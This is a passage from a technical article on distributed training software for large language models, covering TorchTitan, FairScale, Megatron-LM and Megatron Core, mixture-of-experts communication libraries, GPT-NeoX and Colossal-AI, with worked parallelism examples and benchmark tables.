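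A researcher can therefore write a model as if for one GPU and choose the degree of each kind of parallelism in a settings file. Liang and colleagues did not have to change the model code for tensor or context parallelism, though PyTorch promises only "minimal changes" in general in TorchTitan's README. A new kind of model still needs its own plan for splitting the matrices.

Full sharding also needs adjusting when combined with pipeline parallelism, because the chips would otherwise gather the same parameters again for every micro-batch. TorchTitan gathers them once, at the first micro-batch, and keeps them until the last one finishes, as in ZeRO stage 2.

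Liang and colleagues tested TorchTitan on H100 GPUs with the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter Llama 3.1 models. In each test they turned on additional techniques and measured the change in speed.

| Parameters | GPUs | Parallelism | Techniques added | Tokens per second per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | FSDP2 | Compiler, 8-bit arithmetic | 6,258 → 9,409 | 50% |
| 8 billion | 128 | FSDP2 | Compiler, 8-bit arithmetic | 5,645 → 9,319 | 65% |
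| 70 billion | 256 | 32-way FSDP2, 8-way tensor | Overlapped tensor parallelism | 897 → 1,010 | 13% |
| 405 billion | 512 | 4-way FSDP2, 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline | Interleaved pipeline | 100 → 130 | 30% |

The compiler, which merges and reorders operations, contributed only 7% on 8 GPUs and 15% on 128, so most of the gain for the smallest model came from 8-bit arithmetic. Overlapped tensor parallelism splits a matrix multiplication into parts and sends the results of one part while the GPU computes the next. An interleaved pipeline gives each GPU several short stages instead of one long one, which reduces idle time.

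These gains are all relative to TorchTitan without the technique in question, so they do not show whether TorchTitan is faster than DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM. Liang and colleagues compared it with those two only in features and amount of code. They also used a non-standard type of H100 and did not know its exact peak speed. They put the smallest model's MFU without 8-bit arithmetic at 33% to 42%.

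The largest test was also far from a full training run. At 130 tokens per second per GPU, 512 GPUs would take about seven years to process the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

In another set of tests, context parallelism let the 8-billion-parameter model train on sequences of 262,144 tokens on eight GPUs, eight times as long as without it, using about the same memory per GPU. Speed fell from 3,890 to 548 tokens per second per GPU, at least partly because attention requires more arithmetic per token in a longer sequence. The 405-billion-parameter model trained on sequences of the same length on 512 GPUs with all four kinds of parallelism, at 16 tokens per second per GPU.

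Liang and colleagues counted 7,000 lines in TorchTitan's core, compared with 93,000 in Megatron-LM and 94,000 in DeepSpeed. A small codebase is easier to understand and change, but TorchTitan also did less. For example, it did not yet fully support mixture-of-experts models. It could also be short partly because PyTorch itself contained the code for sharding and communication.

Much of the work since then has gone into mixture-of-experts models. In March 2026, PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* described training a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 model on 256 B200 GPUs. The DeepEP communication library made training 32% faster, and 8-bit arithmetic in the experts raised the gain to 41%. The team could not use 8-bit arithmetic in the model's other layers because PyTorch's compiler did not yet support combining it with PyTorch's own tensor parallelism.

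NVIDIA reported in 2026 that its engineers' contributions had made TorchTitan about six times as fast with the same model on its GB300 systems. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, TorchTitan kept 97% of its speed per GPU, close to the 98.5% of Megatron Core, the central part of NVIDIA's own library. Developers have also used TorchTitan on more than the 512 GPUs of the original tests. PyTorch's *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* covers runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,856 B200s, and a talk at PyTorch Conference Europe (2026) covered mixture-of-experts training on more than 2,000 GPUs.

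TorchTitan still changes quickly. Its README recommends the latest nightly build of PyTorch for the newest features, and even TorchTitan's stable releases depend on particular nightly builds. Some users still find that the main project changes too slowly. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* explains that the company keeps its own fork because TorchTitan has to work for everyone, while the fork only has to work for Nous. The company had to add DeepEP itself when TorchTitan's expert parallelism was still very inefficient. It credits TorchTitan's design for how few of its changes conflict with those in the main project.

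### What remains of FairScale

FairScale's last release, version 0.4.13, came out on 11 December 2022, according to the release list in Meta AI's *FairScale*, but work on the code continued. Facebook Research's *Pull requests* lists a proposed change from May 2024 titled "Llama4 FP8 Training Debug", almost a year before Meta released Llama 4. This suggests that people at Meta were still using FairScale for their own models long after FSDP had moved to PyTorch. The most recent change dates from 26 April 2025, and Good First Issue's *facebookresearch repositories* still listed that date in August 2026. The README now describes FairScale's version of FSDP as a historical reference and a place for experiments, and directs users to PyTorch.

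This is a good outcome for an experimental library. Everyone who installs PyTorch now has FSDP, and PyTorch's developers are still improving it. The PyTorch Foundation reports that version 2.13, from 2026, lets FSDP2 overlap more of its communication on large clusters. FairScale's method has lasted more than its code, since FSDP2 has dropped the joined array that FairScale used.

FairScale also had an advantage over most experimental libraries because Meta, which developed it, was the main developer of PyTorch and still controlled PyTorch when FSDP moved there. Three of the people whom PyTorch credits with FairScale's FSDP, Myle Ott, Sam Shleifer and Min Xu, also co-wrote the 2023 paper on PyTorch's version, whose authors all worked at Meta. An outside team would have had to persuade another organization's maintainers to accept and maintain its code.

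People who still use FairScale have to do some work whether they keep it or switch to something else. The README lists only PyTorch versions up to a preview of 1.11 as tested, and in May 2023 a user reported in Facebook Research's *Issues* that a test failed with PyTorch 2.0. Those who keep FairScale can stay on an old version of PyTorch, which will not support the newest GPUs, or maintain their own fork of FairScale.

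Users leaving FairScale are better off moving straight to FSDP2, because PyTorch also plans to retire the first version of FSDP. *Getting Started with Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2)*, by Feng, Constable and Mao, gives instructions for users of the first version, and much of its advice also applies to FairScale. Users apply FSDP2 to each layer, then to the whole model, and only then create the optimizer.

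Saved models need more care, because FairScale's files may contain pieces of joined arrays instead of complete parameters. The safest way to move these models to PyTorch is to rebuild the full parameters with FairScale's function while the old installation still works, then let PyTorch divide them again. PyTorch adopted only some of FairScale's features, so anyone who depends on one of the others has to find a replacement or maintain that code alone.

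## How does Megatron-LM divide a model among chips?

Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA introduced in 2019, divides both the storage of a model and the computation inside its layers among chips. DeepSpeed's ZeRO and PyTorch's FSDP divide only the storage, so each chip still computes whole layers. NVIDIA added pipeline parallelism to Megatron-LM when models outgrew a single server, and had to rework the layout again for mixture-of-experts models.

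### Splitting the matrices of one layer

Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by a large matrix A, applies a nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies those by a second matrix B. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues showed in *Megatron-LM* (2019) that two chips can share this work and communicate only once in the forward pass if they split A by columns and B by rows.

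Suppose a token consists of the numbers (1, 2), A has the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and B has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). Let the nonlinear function replace negative numbers with zero, a simpler version of the function in the paper. A single chip would get (1, 3) after A and (5, 13) after B. Two chips get the same answer this way:

| Step | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column of A that the chip holds | (3, −1) | (1, 1) |
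| Token times column | 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1 | 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| After the nonlinear function | 1 | 3 |
| Row of B that the chip holds | (2, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Result times row | (2, 1) | (3, 12) |
| After the all-reduce | (5, 13) | (5, 13) |

Splitting A by rows would require more communication. Chip 1 would compute 1 × (3, 1) = (3, 1) and chip 2 would compute 2 × (−1, 1) = (−2, 2). The chips would have to add these results before applying the function, because applying it to each result first would give (3, 1) + (0, 2) = (3, 3) instead of (1, 3).

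Attention follows the same pattern. Megatron-LM splits the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values by columns, so that each chip gets complete heads. With 32 heads and 8 chips, each chip computes 4 heads on its own. Megatron-LM splits the output matrix, which combines the heads, by rows, and one all-reduce adds up the chips' results. Together, the two blocks therefore need two all-reduces in the forward pass. They need two more in the backward pass, because every chip used each block's whole input and the chips have to add up their gradients for it.

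At the end of the model, another large matrix gives each token a score for every entry in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Each chip calculates its part of the prediction error from its own scores, and the chips exchange only a few numbers per token, because collecting all the scores on every chip would be slow.

Shoeybi and colleagues split the model by adding only a few operations in ordinary PyTorch, with no special compiler. Their baseline, a 1.2-billion-parameter model on one V100, ran at 39 trillion floating-point operations per second. With 8-way tensor and 64-way data parallelism, 512 V100s trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model at 76% of the baseline speed per GPU.

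### Keeping a pipeline busy

Megatron-LM uses tensor parallelism inside a server and pipeline parallelism between servers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports that tensor parallelism worked well up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s. Larger models had to span several servers, where tensor parallelism sends too much data. For b sequences of s tokens with h numbers each, every GPU in a tensor-parallel group of t exchanges 8bsh(t − 1)/t numbers per layer, or 7bsh in a group of eight. A pipeline stage passes on only bsh numbers in the forward pass and receives as many gradients in the backward pass, no matter how many layers it contains.

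The price of a pipeline is idle time. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage takes a time T to run one micro-batch forward and backward. Each stage then has mT of work. The last stage has to wait for p − 1 forward passes before its first micro-batch arrives. When it has finished, it waits for p − 1 backward passes while the gradients travel back to the first stage. Its idle time is therefore (p − 1)T, and so is that of every other stage, although the waiting falls at different moments. Dividing by mT gives the ratio of idle to working time:

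(p − 1)T ÷ mT = (p − 1)/m

For 8 stages and 64 micro-batches, this is 7/64, or 10.9%. More micro-batches would reduce it further, but they require a larger batch.

The order of the forward and backward passes also affects memory use. In the simplest schedule, which Google's GPipe used, the stages run all forward passes and then all backward passes, so each stage must keep the activations of all 64 micro-batches. Megatron-LM starts the backward passes as early as possible and then alternates between one forward and one backward pass. The idle time stays the same, but each stage holds activations for at most 8 micro-batches at once.

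Narayanan and colleagues also reduced the idle time itself by interleaving. With 16 layers on 4 GPUs, the first GPU normally holds layers 1 to 4, but in an interleaved schedule it holds layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, so a micro-batch passes through every GPU twice. Each visit takes half as long, and the pipeline fills and empties in half the time. With v groups of layers per GPU, the ratio becomes (p − 1)/(vm). For 8 stages and 64 micro-batches, the ratio is 5.5% with two groups and 2.7% with four, but the traffic between stages also grows by a factor of v.

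To make room for this traffic, Narayanan and colleagues removed duplicate transfers between servers. After the all-reduce, all eight GPUs in a tensor-parallel group hold the same output, and each would normally send a full copy to the next server. Instead, each GPU sends a different eighth through its own network card, and the receiving GPUs reassemble the output over NVLink. Interleaving made training up to about 10% faster with this change, but without it was slower than the ordinary schedule for large batches.

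The largest test ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, combining 8-way tensor, 64-way pipeline and 6-way data parallelism. Each GPU ran at 163 trillion FLOPs per second, or 52% of its peak. Narayanan and colleagues estimated from this speed that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. Their FLOP count included recomputing activations, which raises the total from six FLOPs per parameter per token to about eight. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which excludes recomputation, was about 39%.

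They also compared Megatron-LM with stage 3 of ZeRO on a model with 175 billion parameters and a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences:

| GPUs | Megatron-LM, trillion FLOPs per second per GPU | ZeRO stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 153 | 144 |
| 768 | 149 | 88 |
| 1,536 | 141 | 44 |

With ZeRO, each GPU processed four sequences per step in the smallest run and only one in the largest, but it still had to collect all the parameters. As the runs grew, the GPUs soon had too little computation to keep them busy during communication. ZeRO ran without tensor parallelism in this test, and Narayanan and colleagues acknowledged that combining the two might help. Microsoft's earlier comparison had put Megatron-LM at a disadvantage instead. Each company compared its own combination of methods with a single method from the other.

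### Sequence parallelism and selective recomputation

Tensor parallelism left one kind of duplication in place. Between the blocks, a model rescales each token's numbers (layer normalization) and randomly sets some to zero (dropout). These steps need little arithmetic, so every GPU in the group repeated them for all tokens. But their activations take up memory on every GPU, as Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues worked out in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022). For a model with a attention heads, one layer's activations take this many bytes per GPU:

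sbh × (10 + 24/t + 5as/(ht))

A larger tensor-parallel group shrinks the last two terms but not the 10. Megatron-LM's sequence parallelism shrinks that one too. It splits each all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. After a block, the reduce-scatter gives each of the eight GPUs the finished results for an eighth of the tokens. Each GPU normalizes only those tokens, and the all-gather restores the full sequence before the next block. The GPUs exchange the same amount of data as before. Unlike DeepSpeed's Ulysses, this method still brings the full sequence to every GPU for each block, so Megatron Core has context parallelism as a separate option for long sequences.

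The term 5as/(ht) comes from the scores that relate every token to every other. GPT-3 has 96 heads (a), sequences of 2,048 tokens (s) and 12,288 numbers per token (h), so 5as/h is 80, compared with 34 for everything else in the layer. Selective recomputation applies only to these values, which take little arithmetic to produce, and adds 2.7% to GPT-3's FLOPs. Recomputing whole layers made training 30% to 40% slower.

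When GPT-3 is trained with 8-way tensor and 8-way pipeline parallelism, the first pipeline stage has 12 of the model's 96 layers. But it holds activations for 8 micro-batches at once, so it stores as much as all 96 layers would for one micro-batch.

| Method | Bytes per layer, as a multiple of sbh | First-stage activations per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism alone | 23 | 56 GB |
| With sequence parallelism | 14.25 | 34 GB |
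| With selective recomputation as well | 4.25 | 10 GB |

At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU also holds 44 gigabytes of model states. The total falls from about 100 gigabytes to 54, which fits on an 80-gigabyte A100. In a test with a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, the two techniques raised the MFU from 42.1% with full recomputation to 54.2%.

### Megatron Core

People often use "Megatron" for two things that share a repository. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* describes Megatron-LM as a reference example with ready-made training scripts, suited to research teams and to learning how distributed training works. Megatron Core, which NVIDIA separated out in January 2024, is the underlying library. It contains the model components, forms of parallelism and optimizer, which other developers can use to build their own training systems. Since December 2025, NVIDIA has developed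 Megatron Core openly on GitHub. Megatron Bridge, a companion tool, converts models to and from Hugging Face's format.

Megatron Core also has its own version of FSDP. Like PyTorch's first version, and unlike FSDP2, it joins the parameters of a module into one array before dividing them. The library can then send data from that array without copying it first. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that this reduced communication overhead by about 10% for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

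NVIDIA tested ordinary models of 2 to 462 billion parameters on up to 6,144 H100s. MFU rose from 41% for the smallest model to 47% or 48% for the largest. Larger models have larger matrices, which GPUs multiply more efficiently.

Adding chips to a fixed job lowers the MFU instead. When NVIDIA trained a model of about 175 billion parameters in batches of 1,152 sequences, the MFU fell from 47% on 96 H100s to 42% on 4,608. The smallest run had 12 sequences for each GPU, and the largest had one for every four GPUs, so there was less arithmetic to overlap with the communication between GPUs. Even so, 48 times as many GPUs made training about 43 times as fast. In a second set of NVIDIA results, the MFU of a 509-billion-parameter model fell from 48% on 1,280 GPUs to 43% on 3,840 with the same batch size. These were speed tests, and NVIDIA did not train the models to completion.

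*MegaScale* (2024), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company ByteDance, provides an outside check on Megatron-LM's speed with ordinary models. It reports an MFU of 48.7% for Megatron-LM with a 175-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. The engineers were presenting their own system, so they had no reason to overstate the speed of NVIDIA's. On 12,288 GPUs, their system's MFU was 14 percentage points higher than Megatron-LM's, partly because it overlapped more of the communication with computation.

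### Why mixture-of-experts models break the older layouts

In an ordinary model, every parameter is used for every token. A larger model needs more chips but also gives them more computation, so communication takes up a stable share of the time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters can grow much faster than the computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so it needs many chips to hold them but gives each chip little to compute.

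The older methods work poorly for mixture-of-experts models. Tensor parallelism cuts matrices that are already small into pieces too small for a GPU to multiply efficiently. Pipeline parallelism alone would need so many stages that idle time becomes a problem, and plain data parallelism stores every expert on every chip. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took up about 70% of the running time for Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't use mixture-of-experts, but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, which does.

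Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and sends the tokens to it. Finn, in *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, uses an example with 8 GPUs in two servers and 16 experts, two on each GPU, where every token goes to two experts. A token that starts on GPU 1 might go through the layer like this:

1. **Route.** A small matrix, the router, gives every expert a score for this token. The two highest are expert 6, with a weight of 0.7, and expert 13, with 0.3.
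2. **Dispatch.** GPU 1 groups its tokens by expert. An all-to-all then sends this token to GPU 3 in the same server and GPU 7 in the other.
3. **Compute.** Each GPU runs its experts on all the tokens it has received. Megatron Core combines the experts' matrix multiplications into one grouped operation, because many small ones would leave much of the GPU unused.
4. **Combine.** A second all-to-all returns the results to GPU 1, which adds 0.7 times the output of expert 6 to 0.3 times that of expert 13.

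In each all-to-all, a GPU sends about T × K × h × (EP − 1)/EP values, where T is the number of tokens on the GPU, K the number of experts per token, h the number of values per token and EP the number of GPUs that share the experts. The last factor excludes tokens whose experts are on the same GPU. With 4,096 tokens, 8 experts per token, 7,168 values per token and 64 GPUs, this comes to 231 million values, or 462 megabytes at 16 bits each. On eight-GPU H100 servers, about 411 megabytes of this must leave the server, which takes at least 8 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts, so the forward and backward passes each need 116 all-to-alls. Without optimization, these can take up to 60% of the training time.

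Memory is also a constraint. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 in 16-bit precision on 256 GPUs would need 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, including 131 for activations. One way Megatron Core reduces this, without a tradeoff, is by applying the router's weight earlier, which saves 26.3 gigabytes per GPU. Usually, the weight is applied after the expert multiplies by its second matrix, so the library has to keep the expert's output until the backward pass to train the router. Megatron Core applies the weight before the second matrix instead. The result is the same, because scaling the input of a matrix multiplication scales its output by the same factor, but the library no longer has to store the outputs.

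### DeepEP and HybridEP

A standard all-to-all makes a separate copy of each token for every expert that will process it. If three of a token's experts are in the same remote server, the same data crosses the slow network three times. DeepSeek's DeepEP library avoids these duplicates by sending the token to that server once, where one GPU forwards it over NVLink to the other GPUs that need it. This suits DeepSeek-V3, whose router limits each token to a few groups of experts. Finn credits DeepEP with setting the pattern for current software of this kind.

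The copying occupies some of a GPU's processors, which then cannot do the model's arithmetic. DeepSeek's *DeepEP* lets users choose how many processors to set aside for this. In an NVIDIA test with DeepSeek-V3, DeepEP used 20, and matrix multiplication became about 20% less efficient.

NVIDIA's HybridEP follows the same principle but needs fewer processors. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel*, 8 are enough to use the full speed of NVLink in an H100 server, and about 4 nearly reach the network cards' limit. HybridEP cuts the data into small chunks and handles several at once. Some threads on the GPU exchange one chunk with other servers while others read the next chunk into a queue and others write an earlier one to its destination. When results are sent back, the GPUs in each server first add up their experts' results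 for each token, so only the partial sum crosses the network.

With 64 GPUs, HybridEP cut the time of one dispatch from 9.2 to 4.6 milliseconds on H100s and from 0.93 to 0.68 milliseconds on GB200s, where all the GPUs are in one NVLink rack. In a full training test on GB200s, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 943 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU with HybridEP and 829 trillion with DeepEP.

Faster exchanges still leave GPUs waiting, so Megatron Core also overlaps them with computation. It runs the forward pass of one micro-batch together with the backward pass of another, so that one computes while the other's tokens are being exchanged. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, this reduced the share of time GPUs spent waiting for expert communication from 30–40% to less than 5%.

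### Parallel Folding

Attention and expert layers work best with different layouts. Attention has large matrices and relates all the tokens in a sequence, so it benefits from tensor and context parallelism. Experts process each token separately, so they are better left whole. Earlier systems used one layout for both and placed the experts within the data-parallel groups, so the degree of expert parallelism could not exceed that of data parallelism.

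For example, 256 GPUs might use 4-way tensor, 2-way context, 8-way data and 4-way pipeline parallelism. Each pipeline stage has 64 GPUs, but the old rule allowed them to spread the experts over only 8. Liu, Yan and colleagues described Parallel Folding in *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025). It arranges the same 64 GPUs as 4 × 2 × 8 for attention and as a single group of 64 for the experts. This works because each GPU holds a different set of tokens after the attention block, and an expert can process tokens from any GPU. Only the pipeline stages have to be the same for both kinds of layer.

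Folding also allows smaller clusters. Under the old rule, 8-way context and 8-way expert parallelism together needed at least 64 GPUs, but with folding they can share 8. If those GPUs are in one server, both kinds of traffic stay on the fast links.

Liu and colleagues compared the MFU of several methods on H100s:

| Model | Experts per layer | FSDP | FSDP with expert parallelism | Megatron Core | With Parallel Folding |
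|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8 | 4.3% | 23.4% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2-57B | 64 | 9.9% | 25.4% | 35.3% | 39.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B with smaller experts | 64 | 2.2% | 9.0% | 17.1% | 28.8% |

The gain was small for Mixtral, which has a few large experts, and large for the version with each expert split into eight. Models with many small experts have since become common, so the last row is more relevant, although its MFU stayed below 30% even with folding. The FSDP figures come from NVIDIA's version of the method in Megatron Core, and PyTorch's version may have performed differently. The tests also dropped tokens once an expert had received its share, to keep the load even. In a separate run of 40 billion tokens without dropping, the model learned as well with folding as without it.

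### DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 and GB300

NVIDIA uses DeepSeek-V3 as its main benchmark for mixture-of-experts training. The table gives the training speed in trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The figures come from the March 2026 report and, for the later software release 26.08, from NVIDIA's *Performance*.

| System | GPUs | March 2026 | Release 26.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
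| H100 | 1,024 | 368 | – |
| GB200 | 256 | 1,048 | 1,276 |
| GB300 | 256 | 1,233 | 1,635 |

On the GB300s, the newer speed is 6,288 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate, 256 GB300s would take about 100 days to train on 14 trillion tokens, roughly the number of tokens DeepSeek used.

NVIDIA measured its own software on its own chips, and it has a commercial interest in both. The March tests also forced the router to send every expert the same number of tokens. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs that hold them take longer to finish. The other GPUs have to wait, so an actual run would probably be slower.

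The size of a reported speedup also depends on the baseline. NVIDIA announced a record of 1,648 trillion FLOPs per second on GB300s and described it as a roughly threefold gain in one hardware generation over earlier GB200 results of 606 trillion. With the same software release on both systems, the GB300 is only 28% faster. Most of the gain therefore comes from software, and NVIDIA credits software with a 1.5-fold gain on GB300s in six months. In the same announcement, NVIDIA reported that Google's JAX framework reached 1,025 trillion on GB300s after NVIDIA's engineers had optimized it.

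The layouts used for these results differ greatly from the 2019 design. On 1,024 H100s, DeepSeek-V3 ran with 2-way tensor parallelism for attention, 8 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism across eight servers. The GB200 has more memory and a much larger NVLink group, so 4 pipeline stages were enough and the experts fitted inside one rack. The GB300 runs used 2 pipeline stages and 32-way expert parallelism. The runs on both newer systems used no tensor parallelism.

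## What did GPT-NeoX and Colossal-AI add?

In 2021, using DeepSpeed's sharding with Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism required combining two codebases. Microsoft and NVIDIA did this in Megatron-DeepSpeed. EleutherAI then built GPT-NeoX, which made the combination easier for outsiders to use, while a group at the National University of Singapore tried to improve on both DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM with Colossal-AI.

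### Megatron-DeepSpeed

The two companies used their joint code to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, describe it as the largest model they knew of that was not a mixture of experts. They took tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM, and pipeline and data parallelism from DeepSpeed. Each copy of the model occupied 280 A100 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism inside a server and 35 pipeline stages across servers. They counted 20 bytes per parameter, so the model states took up 10.6 terabytes, or about 38 gigabytes per GPU. An 80-gigabyte A100 could hold that without ZeRO, which the joint code also offered.

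Each GPU held one 280th of the model, about 1.9 billion numbers, and had to average gradients only with the GPUs that held the same part of the other copies. Smith and colleagues measured the speed with 8, 10 and 12 copies and a fixed batch of 1,920 sequences. The last column shows the share of time the pipeline is busy, m/(m + p − 1), assuming each micro-batch is one sequence.

| GPUs | Copies | Seconds per step | Trillion FLOPs per second per GPU | Pipeline busy |
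|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 | 88% |
| 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 | 85% |
| 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 | 82% |

With more copies of the model, each copy gets fewer sequences, and its pipeline spends more of the step filling and emptying. This accounts for more than half of the loss in speed. Megatron-LM with its own pipeline had already reached 163 trillion on a trillion-parameter model, though with a different layout, so there is no sign that the joint code was faster. The joint code mattered more as a starting point for other projects. The BLOOM project used a version of it, and EleutherAI's *Training LLMs* describes GPT-NeoX as built on it.

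### GPT-NeoX

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open, and became a non-profit institute in 2023. Its library, GPT-NeoX, borrows most of its parallelism from other libraries. The additions listed in EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX* mainly reduce a research group's work.

Users specify the settings for a run in text files, which the launcher merges. One file can define the model and another the cluster, so users can move a model to a new machine without changing its definition. The library has ready-made settings for Pythia, PaLM, Falcon and the first two generations of Llama. It can also train Mamba and RWKV models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with all the others.

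GPT-NeoX was designed with particular attention to academic supercomputers. The simplest way to start a job is to log in to every server and launch the program there, but many of these machines block this and use their own scheduling software. GPT-NeoX supports several schedulers, and its documentation explains how to add another. Researchers have run it on Summit and Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Polaris at Argonne and LUMI in Finland.

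The library's first big product was GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022) trained it on 96 A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, in twelve servers from the cloud company CoreWeave. They used 2-way tensor and 4-way pipeline parallelism, so each eight-GPU server held one copy of the model, and only gradients and optimizer traffic crossed between servers.

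This run shows why combining the methods was useful. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states take 320 gigabytes, which is all the memory of one server and leaves none for activations. Black and colleagues therefore sharded the optimizer values across the copies of the model, as in stage 1 of ZeRO. Each server then held 80 gigabytes of parameters and gradients plus a twelfth of the 240 gigabytes of optimizer values, for a total of 100 gigabytes, or 12.5 gigabytes per GPU.

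EleutherAI also changed the model to reduce communication. Normally the feed-forward block works on the output of the attention block, so the chips in a tensor-parallel group need an all-reduce between the two. In GPT-NeoX-20B both blocks start from the same input, so each chip can add its two partial results first, and the group needs only one all-reduce per layer in the forward pass. The same change had made training 15% faster in an earlier library by one of the team.

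Each GPU ran at 117 trillion FLOPs per second, about 37% of its peak. Training took 150,000 steps of 3.15 million tokens, or about 470 billion tokens in total. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, that would take 58 days, or 78 if the reported speed includes recomputed activations. The run was too long to allow experiments at full scale, so the team estimated the learning rate from the values OpenAI had published for a smaller and a larger model. When they found a mistake in their normalization code, training was too far along to restart, but small tests suggested it did no harm.

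EleutherAI released the finished model along with 150 checkpoints from the course of training. It was for a time the largest openly available language model, apart from mixture-of-experts models. Other groups then used the library for their own models:

- EleutherAI trained the Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters), which researchers use to study how training proceeds, and Korean models of up to 12.8 billion.
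- Stability AI trained StableLM and Together.ai trained RedPajama-INCITE, both in sizes of 3 and 7 billion.
- Oak Ridge trained FORGE, a 26-billion-parameter model for science.
- The largest models on EleutherAI's list are Llemma (34 billion), for mathematics, and Latxa (70 billion), for Basque. Both continued the training of existing Llama models, which requires far less computation than starting from nothing.

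"GPT-NeoX" is the name of both the training library and a model architecture. NVIDIA's *GPT-NeoX / Pythia* lists Databricks' Dolly and OpenAssistant under the architecture, which does not mean that their developers used the library.

### Colossal-AI's two-dimensional split

Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism cuts each matrix in only one dimension, so every chip needs the whole input of a block and ends with the whole output. Yang You's group in Singapore addressed this weakness in *An Efficient 2D Method for Training Super-Large Deep Learning Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021). They arranged the chips in a square and cut both the weights and the activations in two dimensions, using SUMMA, a known method for multiplying matrices.

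Suppose four chips in a two-by-two grid have to multiply the activations X, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the weights W, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each chip starts with one number from each matrix. In round 1, the chips in the left column send their X values along their rows, and the chips in the top row send their W values along their columns. In round 2, the right column sends its X values and the bottom row sends its W values in the same way. Each chip multiplies the X and W values from each round and adds the two products.

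| Chip | Holds of X and W | Round 1 | Round 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 and 5 | 1×5 = 5 | 2×7 = 14 | 19 |
| Top right | 2 and 6 | 1×6 = 6 | 2×8 = 16 | 22 |
| Bottom left | 3 and 7 | 3×5 = 15 | 4×7 = 28 | 43 |
| Bottom right | 4 and 8 | 3×6 = 18 | 4×8 = 32 | 50 |

The results are the four entries of the product, each already on a different chip and ready for the next multiplication. In a real model, each number in the table is a large block of numbers. No chip stores a full copy of the activations, and each communicates only with the chips in its own row and column.

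The cost is that weights have to travel as well, whereas in Megatron-LM they stay where they are. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Colossal-AI*, give the total number of values that p chips transfer for one square weight matrix. S_X is the number of activations in the input, S_W the number of weights, and j the side of the square, so that p = j²:

One-dimensional: 2(p − 1) × S_X

Two-dimensional: 3(j − 1) × (S_X + S_W)

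On 64 chips, Megatron-LM transfers 126 S_X and the two-dimensional split transfers 21 (S_X + S_W). In the paper's example, a batch of 32 sequences of 512 tokens with 1,024 numbers per token, there are sixteen times as many activations as weights, and the two-dimensional split transfers less than a fifth as much as Megatron-LM. It transfers more than Megatron-LM when a matrix has more than five times as many weights as there are activations. For example, when a model as wide as GPT-3, with 12,288 numbers per token, processes a single sequence of 2,048 tokens at a time, there are six weights for every activation, and the two-dimensional split transfers 147 S_X.

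Xu and colleagues used a more cautious count that included the several steps it takes to pass a block along a row. If the logarithm in their formula is base 2, the two methods are nearly equal on 64 chips, even with a large batch.

The measured speedups also depend on the hardware and the batch:

| Source | Hardware | Two-dimensional split compared with Megatron-LM's |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 64 RTX 5000s in 16 servers, batches of 384 and 30 | 1.48 times as fast |
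| Xu and colleagues | The same, with a smaller model, batches of 24 and 12 | 1.11 times |
| Li and colleagues | 64 P100s in 64 servers, batches of 512 and 128 | 2.76 times |
| Li and colleagues | 4 A100s, NVLink only between neighbours | About 1.4 times |
| Li and colleagues | 4 A100s, NVLink between all | Slower |

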